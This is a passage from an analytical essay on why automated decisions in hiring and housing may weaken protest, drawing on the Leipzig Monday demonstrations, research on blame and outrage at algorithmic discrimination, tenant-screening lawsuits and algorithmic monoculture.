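Slee objects that before an uprising, nobody can distinguish a nation whose people hide their views from one whose people are content. Anonymous polls could help, but only if people see the results. Every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was not meant for the public, including their own friends and acquaintances. Officials could therefore learn what citizens thought without citizens learning one another's views.

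Kuran's model fits diffuse control less well. The citizens in his model keep quiet because others may punish them for backing the losing side, whereas a woman who complains about hiring software has less to fear. But she still doesn't know how many others would complain with her.

### Mondays in Leipzig

From the early 1980s a small congregation met every Monday at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig, East Germany, to pray for peace. About 1,200 people gathered there with banners on 4 September 1989, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Three weeks later the police closed the roads from the church to the market after the prayers, so the crowd went to a large square instead and met people who had been waiting in the side streets. About 5,000 of them then marched along the city's ring road, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's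 *September 25, 1989*. People could join without an invitation if they knew when the prayers ended.

Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, counts demonstrations in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell. Other sources give estimates for October. The museum's *October 2, 1989* gives up to 20,000 for that day, and the City of Leipzig's *The Peaceful Revolution* gives 70,000 for 9 October. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported at least 100,000 on 16 October, and German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives an estimated 250,000 a week later.

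Opp, Voss and Gern (1995) stress in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that no group organised the gathering of 9 October. Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, credit the large demonstrations partly to "existing coordinating mechanisms", and the prayers were an obvious one. The authorities had sent many activists to prison for several months, but everyone still knew when and where the next gathering would be. The security forces knew too, and they were armed and waiting on 9 October. The demonstrators needed courage, but they also needed the party leadership to hold its forces back, as Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* acknowledges.

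The regular date also let people track the size of the movement. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and argues that they gave people new information about how bad the regime was. Somebody who stayed at home one week could learn how many had gone and decide again the next. On 16 October the official news agency and the main television news broke with tradition and reported the march, so each viewer knew that the whole country had heard about it. The demonstrations faded once people had little left to learn from them.

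A calculation by Lohmann shows how much can depend on expectations. Ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each gains 1 if it falls, and each has a private cost of revolting that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Revolting is worthwhile only if that cost is lower than the probability that exactly two of the other nine revolt, since only then is one more person decisive. If everyone expects nobody to revolt, nobody does. But if everyone expects the others to revolt whenever their cost is below about 0.28, each does best to follow the same rule, and the revolt succeeds about 57 per cent of the time. In a third solution, the cutoff is about 0.036 and the regime almost always survives. The ten people and their grievances are the same in every case, so a date on which they expect one another to act could determine whether they revolt.

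Lohmann used the calculation to argue against Opp and his co-authors, who thought people took part because they overestimated their own influence. Opp replied that surveys of the protesters were better evidence than a model with unrealistic assumptions. But the surveys date from 1990, when the respondents already knew they had won, and Lohmann reasonably doubts they would have given the same answers after a defeat.

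The Leipzig protests are better evidence about coordination than about diffuse control. On their banners, protesters demanded free elections, unrestricted travel and free media. A single party had already made itself the target by blocking all three, so people with different complaints did not have to discuss whom to oppose. The prayers gave them a place and a time to gather.

### Whether the focal point has to be a person

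Granovetter says that he starts from people's preferences and does not ask where they come from. The people in his model choose whether to join, not whom to oppose. Kuran assumes a government and at least a small core of opposition to it. Neither explains how people come to see a harm as a wrong that someone committed, through what the sociologist William Gamson called an injustice frame. Diffuse control may prevent people from seeing harm that way. Slee adds that such models leave out symbols and collective identity, largely because these are hard to quantify.

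Slee also suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more, and he questions the assumption that people join them because they are safer. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a German experiment that fits his suggestion. When politically interested people learned how many had attended major climate demonstrations, they thought the movement more effective, although their views on the environment did not change. However, ECONtribute, a German economics research cluster, reports that left-wing activists were 5.8 percentage points more likely to join a demonstration if they expected a high turnout on their own side, while right-wing activists were 6.1 points less likely.

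Leaderless protesters have rallied around many things besides a person. In Egypt in 2011 they rallied around a date, 25 January, a public holiday honouring the police. In 2020 English school-leavers protested after they had all received their algorithm-generated grades on the same morning. In 2017 women around the world used the hashtag #MeToo to describe abuse by thousands of different men. This resembles the example of ten protests that everyone can see as one cause, because the women could act together without a common abuser. Even so, it took the exposure of one famous man, the film producer Harvey Weinstein, to start it.

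A focal point doesn't have to be a person, but a crowd that wants a concession still needs somebody who can grant it. In Santiago in October 2019, the focal point was a 30-peso increase in the metro fare. Students jumped the turnstiles, and later that month more than a million people gathered around the city's best-known square. A panel of experts had set the new fare using a formula set by law. The president suspended the increase within two weeks, but by then the crowds had moved on to other grievances and many people were calling for him to resign.

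## Blame and anger when a machine makes the decision

The people in Granovetter's and Kuran's crowds already know whom they are angry with. William Gamson's *Talking Politics* (1992) examines how people get that far, by studying how American working people discussed nuclear power, affirmative action, troubled industries and the Arab-Israeli conflict. Gamson thought that to act together, people need a sense of injustice, a belief that they can change things (which he called agency), and an identity as a "we", typically opposed to a "they". He wrote that without an adversary, the target of their action is likely to remain an abstraction such as hunger, disease, poverty or war.

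Injustice, in Gamson's sense, requires people to feel indignant about an outcome as well as think it unfair. To feel indignant, they must be aware of human actors with motives who bear some of the blame. People who attribute their suffering to impersonal forces learn to "accept what cannot be changed and make the best of it". The woman whom forty employers' software has rated poorly may well think her treatment unfair, but if she pictures only a program at work, she has nobody to be indignant with.

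Gamson knew that blame explains only part of why people stay at home. Someone with a sick child may agree with a protest's aims and still miss it. Others join a protest first and form their political views there. So it is worth measuring both how much less people blame anyone when a machine made the decision and how much more they protest when they can name a culprit.

A machine could interfere with the blaming step in the sequence of naming, blaming and claiming, even when people have no trouble naming the harm. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reformers usually help too late in this sequence. Waiving court fees or setting up small claims courts gives a further advantage to people who have already decided that somebody wronged them. A right to appeal against automated decisions could have the same defect, because it would help applicants who suspect the software but not those who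 blame themselves.

### Who owed the Russians their wages

In the 1990s millions of Russians worked without receiving their wages. At the peak of the crisis, about 70 per cent of the workforce was owed some $10 billion, yet protest remained rather limited. Javeline (2003), in *Protest and the Politics of Blame*, attributes the limited protest to the difficulty of working out who was to blame. The federal government owed wages to its own employees, and it also failed to pay enterprises for goods and services, so some of them could not pay their workers. Enterprises failed to pay their taxes, so the government ran short of money. Workers could also reasonably blame local governments, their managers or international organisations.

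Javeline's article *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (2003) uses a national survey of 2,026 Russian adults, conducted in 1998 at the height of the crisis. The minority who blamed a specific culprit, or who named someone specific who could solve the problem, protested more than those who did neither. Javeline attributes the difference to how much people have to work out before they protest. A worker who blames only the factory's director has to consider whether the director would retaliate and whether he has the money, while a worker who blames six parties has to consider this for all six and may still picket the wrong one.

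She finds the usual explanations of Russian passivity less convincing. Some scholars thought workers were too poor to risk their jobs, while others thought the shadow economy had left them too well off to bother protesting. A lack of leverage doesn't explain much either, because teachers kept striking even though they won few concessions and closing a school doesn't paralyse a city the way a power cut does.

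Javeline believes that complicated grievances lead to less protest than simple ones. This is the part of her argument that matters most for diffuse control, but her survey leaves it open. She tested only whether, among people with the same complicated grievance, those with a specific target in mind protest more. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who go to a rally hear speeches about who is to blame.

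Organisers can also supply a culprit when people don't have one. Javeline found that organisers' efforts made more difference to people who were vague about whom to blame. Russia's official trade unions were badly placed to name one, because they depended on the federal government's goodwill to keep their assets. The slogan of their national protest in March 1997, "For Work, Pay and Social Guarantees", included no culprit. Many demonstrators still carried placards demanding the president's resignation.

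Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord*, tested Gamson's idea on people who were already protesting. Researchers handed out questionnaires at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. In the 5,495 replies that Ketelaars used, people explained in their own words why they had come, who was to blame and what should happen next. She checked how many repeated the points in the organisers' texts. When organisers blamed a specific person, party or organisation, about 35 per cent of respondents did so too. The figure was 22 per cent for a general group such as "banks" and 13 per cent for an abstract cause such as "the economic system".

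Yet about a quarter of the blame in the organisers' texts fell on abstract causes, and the share was about two fifths in protests against discrimination, which were among the most visible demonstrations of the period. People do march against abstract causes, even if these may make poor targets. A survey of marchers cannot measure how many others stayed at home because they lacked a better target.

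### A specialist and a program

Amazon developed a hiring program that marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and says it never used it. The case inspired the main experiments on anger at machines, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). The eight studies had nearly 4,000 participants, or about 3,570 after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

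Most participants read about AeonTech, an invented technology company that gets many applications from women engineers but hires almost none of them. An audit traces the cause to the first round of screening, where applications are rated from one to five stars. Half the participants read that a human-resources specialist had systematically given women fewer stars. The other half read the same story with a self-learning program in place of the specialist.

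The table shows average answers from four of the studies, all on scales from 0 to 100. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

| What participants rated | Human specialist | Program | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How prejudiced the specialist or program was | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| How objective it was | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
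| Their outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |
| Their outrage at the company, once they knew | 60 | 65 | not significant |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 | 0.61 |

The third row shows what Bigman and colleagues call the algorithmic outrage deficit, which means that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm commits it. The gap is modest (d = 0.42). If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the specialist would be angrier about 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. People who read about the program were still fairly angry.

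Bigman and colleagues think the deficit arises because people don't believe that a program dislikes women. When they controlled for how prejudiced each participant thought the specialist or program was, the difference in outrage was close to zero. This analysis can't establish causation, because people who are already angry may conclude that the offender was prejudiced. So in the sixth study the researchers varied the apparent motive themselves.

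Some participants in that study were told that the program came from a company founded and managed by men, which had a reputation for being hostile to women and paying them less. Others were told that it came from a company founded by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of male and female programmers. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 5.85 when a human had discriminated and 5.52 when a program had, with no information about its programmers. Outrage at the program rose to 5.83, about the same as for a human, when participants were told about the sexist company, and fell to 4.96 when they were told about the egalitarian one.

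Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist company, without thinking any differently about the program. That would matter little to an organiser, since the anger came back either way. The result for the egalitarian company is more troubling, because women applicants had lost out just as much and a firm could reduce public anger by publicising who wrote its software.

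The deficit is probably real, since it has appeared repeatedly, but it may be smaller than the headline study suggests. In two of the eight studies, the first batch of participants showed no significant difference in outrage between human and program, and the researchers then recruited more people. They publicly registered this decision and corrected for it. Five further replications, covering race and age as well as sex, found effect sizes (d) from 0.26 to 0.80. The lowest came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. In that sample, the deficit was clear among men but narrowly missed statistical significance among women, the group discriminated against.

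Understanding the technology doesn't seem to remove the deficit. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew most about AI showed the largest deficit, and those who said they knew least showed none. This is evidence against the hope that public education about algorithms will make people angrier at them. But employees wanted the company to apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women, the kinds of things protesters ask for, about equally whichever version they had read.

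In the liability study, the 225 participants, all men, judged whether AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination, after reading that this required intentional prejudice. Those who cleared the company because software has no prejudices may just have been applying the rule. The effect on the applicants is the same either way. Where courts require proof of intent, as Hayward says American courts came to do, a company might do better with a jury if it can attribute the decision to a program.

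### The wish to punish

Wanting to punish someone is closer to action than being angry with them. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, measured the desire to punish in six Chinese experiments on discrimination by sex, ethnicity, age and educational background. In the first, participants wanted to punish the human slightly more than the algorithm, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (d = 0.27). The difference was clearer in the second, where the desire to punish averaged 5.11 for the human and 4.60 for the algorithm (d = 0.38).

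Xu and colleagues attribute participants' weaker wish to punish algorithms to their belief that algorithms have less free will than humans. In the fourth experiment, the wish to punish averaged 3.94 for an algorithm without free will, 4.56 for one with it and 4.98 for a human. Making the algorithm seem more human also increased the wish to punish it. In the sixth experiment, the scores were 4.43 for a plain algorithm, 4.97 for a humanlike one and 5.52 for a human.

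Bigman and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got a different result. They described the same screening program either as a tool that calculates or as something "just like a human" that forms tastes and opinions. People who read the second description rated the program as more prejudiced, at 60 out of 100 rather than 46, but outrage stayed at 52. They argue that people are also more willing to trust and forgive a machine that seems human, which cancels the effect of the higher perceived prejudice.

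This disagreement bears on AI agents, which make plans and justify them in fluent prose. They look much more like someone with motives than a program that assigns stars does. If the Chinese results carry over, people will want to punish an agent more than they would a scoring formula. That may not help protesters, because people who are angry only at the agent put no pressure on anyone who could change the decision.

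### The people behind the program

People often do blame the humans behind a machine's decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but did not blame the system itself more. The paper warns that this mild reaction to the machine could help to normalise stereotypes. For someone trying to organise a protest, however, the developer and the user are the right people to blame. A review, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describes research on customers who lose out through bad service. Participants held a robot less responsible for the mistake than a human worker, but held the company more responsible when a robot made it.

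The best evidence against a deficit for organisations is a Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 people, reported by Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. The researchers set down their hypotheses in advance. They found that citizens held a public body no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. But citizens held it more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one that came from outside. If these findings hold, an official who wants to avoid blame gains little by automating a decision, but may gain something by buying the software from a supplier instead of developing it in-house.

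This is compatible with the fourth row of the table, because Bigman's participants ended up no less angry at AeonTech, even though they were less angry at what the program did. Before they heard about any discrimination, they resented the company more for using a program (24 out of 100) than for using a specialist (11). News of the discrimination then raised their anger less if the company used a program, but from a higher starting point. The evidence on organisations is still mixed. When Bigman and colleagues asked people to judge two discriminating companies side by side, people judged the one using a program slightly less harshly (54 against 60). They also gave the company using a program less credit when its hiring favoured women.

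People can get angry at a company for its choice of software. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) asked people to react to a company that had chosen between two algorithms for hiring or dismissing staff. One predicted performance accurately but was biased against one gender, and the other was fair but less accurate. The choice affected how much participants condemned or admired the company, and those feelings affected whether they would speak badly or well of it. Their approval of the fair algorithm depended on how much less accurate it was. The experiments had no human decision-maker for comparison, so they can't confirm or refute the deficit. They do suggest that talking about the managers who picked the software could be a way round it.

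### Less anger, less trust

People can be calm about a program's bias and still object to its use. Bigman's participants found it less acceptable for a program to screen applications than for a specialist (57 versus 73). *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that delegating decisions to a program is itself a source of outrage. It says people feel dehumanised when something with no understanding of fairness makes decisions that call for a conscience, and resent the humans in charge, who can avoid guilt by leaving the moral burden to the program.

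This second kind of anger might be easier to organise around. Campaigners who object to any computer deciding who gets an interview need only know that one does, whereas showing that a program is biased takes data that the company usually holds. But not everyone distrusts algorithms. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues cite studies in which people found them fairer than human decision-makers, less fair, or about the same.

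Most of the other experiments asked onlookers to judge what had happened to somebody else, but *For Me or Against Me* studied people who received the decision themselves. They reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision when it came from AI than when it came from a human, because they thought the AI fairer. They may sometimes have been right, since an unfavourable decision need not be discriminatory. But this is the least encouraging result for would-be protesters, because the people a decision hurts are the obvious ones to start a protest. If they conclude that the machine was probably fair, they will have no complaint for anyone to organise around.

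### From a slider to a street

None of these experiments measured protest. In the main study of outrage, participants received 30 cents to read a short story about a fictional company and record their responses on sliders. The study didn't test whether they would give up a day off or risk a job to protest.

Average anger is a poor guide to how many people would protest, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that only the angriest 5 per cent of people would protest against the specialist, and that protesting against the program takes the same level of anger. If answers to both versions were equally spread around their averages, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations would cut the share of protesters from 5 per cent to about 2. But Bigman's participants disagreed more about the program than about the specialist, and wider disagreement leaves more people at the angry end. With the spreads they reported,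 the share falls only to about 4 per cent. Both figures assume a bell curve, although the real scale stopped at 100 and so could not record differences in anger above that point.

Whether others then stay at home too depends on the missing people's participation thresholds, and the experiments don't show which people the deficit quietens.

At most, the evidence supports a small to moderate reduction in anger at the decision itself, roughly a quarter to two fifths of a standard deviation, when people see only the program. Anger at the organisation may barely fall. Javeline's survey suggests that unclear blame discourages protest, but it concerned unpaid wages rather than software, and it compared people who blamed someone specific with people who didn't. Multiplying her result by Bigman's would be meaningless. It is reasonable to expect somewhat fewer people to protest against a program than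 against a bigot, and more to protest once a reporter identifies the manager who bought the program.

Bigman's participants also had information that a rejected applicant lacks. The researchers told them that AeonTech hired almost no women, at which stage this happened, and that an audit had discovered why. The woman with the gap in her work history learns none of this from her rejection email, which only thanks her for her interest.

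## How automated decisions keep people from seeing a common grievance

Suppose the woman with the gap in her work history earns $5,400 a month from two jobs and also applies for a flat in a large building. Six systems and rules affect the result, and she will hear about very few of them.

A woman doesn't see an advert for a cheaper building nearby. The building's agent paid for the advert, but the platform's software predicted that people like her rarely click on such adverts and showed it to others. The platform could change how the software chooses, and the agent could pay to reach more people. Neither the woman nor the thousands of others who didn't get the advert notice that it's missing.

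She applies for the more expensive flat instead. A screening company gives her a score of 446 on a scale from 200 to 800, partly because she ran up debts while caring for her mother, but she doesn't see the score. The company uses the same formula for everyone who applies for a flat from its other customers, and it could change that formula.

Meanwhile, pricing software that has led to lawsuits has recommended raising the rent from $1,760 to $1,850. The landlord could ignore the recommendation but accepts it. The woman sees only the new price, as do applicants at other buildings that use the software. Because this landlord requires tenants to earn three times the rent, the minimum income has gone up from $5,280 to $5,550, and she no longer earns enough.

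A landlord used to accept applicants who scored 440. Then an insurer's model predicted fewer claims from buildings whose tenants all score at least 450, and the insurer offered a discount to landlords who set that minimum. The insurer could drop the condition, and a regulator might be able to forbid it. An applicant rejected for scoring 440 has no dealings with the insurer, although its model affects applicants at every building it covers on these terms.

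The landlord's head office has set the system at all its buildings to decline anyone who misses either limit. A manager at head office could change the setting in a minute. The leasing agent who showed the woman round sees the word "declined" and passes it on.

A woman who has been refused a tenancy appeals, attaching references from two earlier landlords. The landlord could pay somebody to read appeals, but a program compares her score and income with the same limits as before and confirms the refusal four minutes later. She receives a standard message and can't tell whether anyone else has received it.

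### Many hands and nobody to answer

The woman failed on both score and income, so the screening company can truthfully tell her that a better score would not have got her the flat. The pricing company can say the same about a lower rent. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. He argued that each official should still be judged by what that person did and could have done. By that standard the landlord has the weakest excuse, since it could have waived both limits.

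American courts have disagreed about how to divide responsibility for automated decisions. Mary Louis, whose housing voucher paid about 69 per cent of her rent, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. The management company turned her down because of her score from SafeRent, a screening company. According to her lawsuit, landlords chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores, and could not alter the algorithm. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) let most of the claims against SafeRent go ahead. SafeRent had argued that landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News in *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. But the judge found that, on the facts alleged, SafeRent "effectively controls the decision", as quoted by Cohen Milstein, a law firm on Louis's side.

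In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about another screening company. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to move in with her. Her landlord refused him because CoreLogic's software had found a criminal record, which turned out to be a pending shoplifting charge. The court held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because the landlord chose which kinds of record to look for and what to do about them. Yet the landlord had earlier said that it didn't know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

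Two differences between the cases may explain their results. CoreLogic's program filtered records by the landlord's criteria, while SafeRent's calculated a score with a secret formula. Kelley also had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations in the SafeRent case were true, whereas the CoreLogic ruling followed a ten-day trial. A refused applicant is unlikely to know which kind of program the landlord used, so she may spend years suing the wrong company.

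When Louis appealed, she sent references showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied, "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." The economist Dan Davies calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. An organisation can therefore escape complaints by leaving a decision to a procedure its staff cannot override. Somebody at the management company had chosen to use SafeRent and to refuse appeals, but Louis's references never led that person to reconsider.

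A SafeRent report also counted against another plaintiff, Monica Douglas, when she applied to a different landlord. She appealed with the help of a local housing group, and the landlord let her have the flat. That this landlord reconsidered when the other had treated the company's report as final suggests that landlords have more control than some of them admit.

People also blame whoever they deal with directly. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a technology they had little control over, protecting the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The leasing agent at Arroyo's building could easily have been blamed this way, since the report the agent received contained only the words "Record(s) Found". TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), based on a survey of renters in California, found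 that only 3 per cent could name the company that had screened them, while 76 per cent named their landlord or property manager.

Landlords set limits and choose suppliers, so people have some reason to blame them. But two people marked down by the same formula at different buildings will blame different landlords, and neither will have a reason to look for the other.

### Outcomes that are hard to compare

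People can complain to a stranger about a poll tax or a curfew because it treats everybody alike, but automated systems often treat even neighbours differently. Dr Silvia Milano of the Oxford Internet Institute describes how online advertising shows people only the information targeted at them, with no opportunity to compare it with what others receive. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that warning consumers would solve this, because even sophisticated people are vulnerable in isolation. Platforms and regulators also lack most of the contextual knowledge they would need to spot the harm themselves. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the argument to profiling in fields such as healthcare and insurance, where isolation can stop people from making sense of their own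 experience.

A problem with a common cause can look like a personal failing. ProPublica reported that a renter named Fuller received a form with the words "credit history" highlighted in yellow and no further explanation. Two people who received the same form would each naturally worry about their own credit history, and both might be embarrassed to mention it.

Some people never apply, so they have no refusal to compare with anyone else's. A community agency in Somerville, Massachusetts, that joined the case against SafeRent said its limited resources kept it from regularly encouraging clients to apply to landlords who used the company's tenant screening. Those clients may have missed a chance at an apartment without being counted among rejected applicants.

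Ranking can have the same effect. If 200 people apply for a flat and the agent calls the 30 the software ranks highest, the person in 140th place may never receive a refusal. She hasn't broken a rule, and nobody has given her an order she could disobey. The agent may think of the ranking as advice, but it determines who gets a call if the agent has no time to read further.

Gradual changes cause a different problem, because they give people no particular day on which to object. Santiago's metro fare went up by 30 pesos on a known date. Suppose instead that a screening company updates its model every month, and its rejection rate rises from 10 to 16 per cent over three years. Each update adds fewer than two rejections per thousand applications. By the end, the company rejects 60 per cent more applicants, but no month was much worse than the one before. The Real Life essay on algorithms and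 bureaucracy adds that engineers tend to alter an algorithm once more than a few people understand it, so by the time victims work out a rule, it may no longer apply.

### The odds of knowing another victim

How likely is a victim to know another one? Suppose a system wrongly refuses a share p of applicants, and one of them knows n other people who have applied. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the chance that at least one of those n people is also a victim is

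1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of people, a victim with 20 acquaintances who are also subject to it has about a 33 per cent chance of knowing another victim (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the system marks down 40 per cent of people, roughly the share of teachers' grades that an English exam algorithm lowered in 2020, the chance exceeds 99.9 per cent.

| Share wrongly treated | Victims expected among 20 acquaintances | Chance of at least one among 20 | Chance of at least one among 5 |
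|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 33% | 10% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% | 41% |
| 40% | 8 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The last column matters because most of a person's friends may not have looked for a flat recently. The figures also assume that victims talk, and if half of them keep quiet, the 33 per cent falls to 18. Even someone who knows another victim may not recognise them as one, because the refusal letters don't distinguish wrongful refusals from justified ones. If the system also refuses 30 per cent of applicants for good reasons, someone with 20 acquaintances will know about six of those, and probably no one whom it refused wrongly.

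The least realistic assumption is that errors fall independently among friends, since people's friends tend to resemble them. Suppose the 2 per cent of errors all fall on a tenth of the population, who know only one another and each face a 20 per cent risk. A victim then has a 99 per cent chance of knowing another victim, but the share of the whole population who know any victim drops from 33 per cent to about 10. Clustering helps victims find one another but hides them from potential allies. It can also make bad treatment seem normal, just as breathlessness seemed normal to the shipyard workers who installed asbestos. If the errors fall on people who see few others, such as full-time carers, clustering doesn't even help the victims find one another.

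The same arithmetic suggests that a small injustice can persist for a long time without anyone conspiring to hide it. A 2 per cent error rate in a system that handles five million applications produces 100,000 victims. If each victim knew 20 other applicants, two thirds of the victims could still know no other victim.

### When the same people fail everywhere

Victims have a better chance of noticing a pattern if many institutions use the same model. Researchers call such sharing algorithmic monoculture, and they mostly worry about it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe the common fear that employers who share an algorithm might all reject an applicant it rates poorly. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) popularised the term "outcome homogenisation" for this result.

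*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data. It examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used a company called pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as their willingness to take risks, and models scored how closely their play resembled that of existing employees. The company stored the results for 330 days, so one poor result could affect several applications. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, universal rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms decided independently. The experiment differed in other ways too, such as covering only entry-level jobs, so the shared supplier may not explain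 the whole gap.

Bommasani and colleagues ran a random sample of applicants from the pymetrics data through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Most people in the data applied only once, and a person can't see a pattern from one rejection.

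Monoculture makes victims rarer but gives each of them more evidence of a problem, as a simplified example shows. Suppose everyone applies to ten landlords, each of whom wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants. If the landlords use independent systems, about 18 per cent of people are wrongly refused at least once, and someone with 20 acquaintances has a 98 per cent chance of knowing a victim. If all ten use the same system, only 2 per cent are victims, and that chance falls to 33 per cent. But each victim has been refused ten times, which is much harder to dismiss as bad luck, and all of them could complain to the same supplier.

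People who are repeatedly rejected by the same automated system may not find the cause. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, which it takes from the writer Cathy O'Neil. Behm was rejected for job after job before he learned that the firms all used the same algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition. TechEquity Collaborative (2023) describes a renter it calls Ms. Jones, whom six apartment complexes turned down. The last rejection letter identified SafeRent as the source of the report on her, but she couldn't provide the documents the company demanded and never saw the report, and she lost her housing voucher.

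Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the harm of monoculture. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The runner-up for one job may come first for the next, once the winner has left the pool. They add that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect, since everyone's result depends directly on one ranking. With many algorithms, results depend on how they interact and even on which firm hires first. Easier detection would help anyone trying to build a case, if someone outside the company can inspect the ranking.

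Protesters may be worst placed when AI models come from different suppliers but reach the same decisions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found on one set of test questions that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been poor candidates for the job, which was the same at every firm. But if the models shared a mistake, the applicants it harmed would have twenty rejections involving several different suppliers, which could make the common cause hard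 to see.

### What records and explanations can reveal

Automation does leave records. A landlord who dislikes carers may never write it down, but anyone with access to a screening program can test it on a thousand invented applicants. Records can also reveal a pattern that the people affected cannot see. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a gap too small to attract scrutiny under the usual American guideline. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that about a tenth of positions put Black applicants at a legally significant disadvantage, and that a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. No applicant or single employer had the data to work this out, and the researchers could do so only because pymetrics gave them access.

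Refusal letters can reveal a common cause. American law generally requires a landlord who turns someone down over a screening report to name the company that supplied it. Louis and Douglas, two rental applicants, applied to different landlords, but SafeRent's part in both refusals let them bring one class action. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* records that SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. SafeRent did not admit fault, but for at least five years it also has to stop giving landlords scores for voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the model.

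These duties often fail in practice. Housing lawyers and advocates surveyed for NCLC's *Digital Denials* reported missing notices and ineffective disputes. Upturn's *Comments to the FHFA on Tenant Protections* counts hundreds of screening companies, each with its own report, so even proper notices may direct two victims to different companies. Organisations that see many cases could connect them, but the Second Circuit ruled that spending money to oppose CoreLogic's practices did not by itself give a fair housing centre standing to sue the company.

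The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness, and requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system to make decisions about them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a former negotiator of the Act who warned that a hiring system could stay outside it indefinitely. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but agrees that the amendment mainly bought time.

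The Act also contains a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision. This right was not postponed, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were, so it is doubtful how far anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Even then, it would cover only part of the flat application. A creditworthiness score would probably count as high-risk, while rent-setting software and a model for insuring buildings would not.

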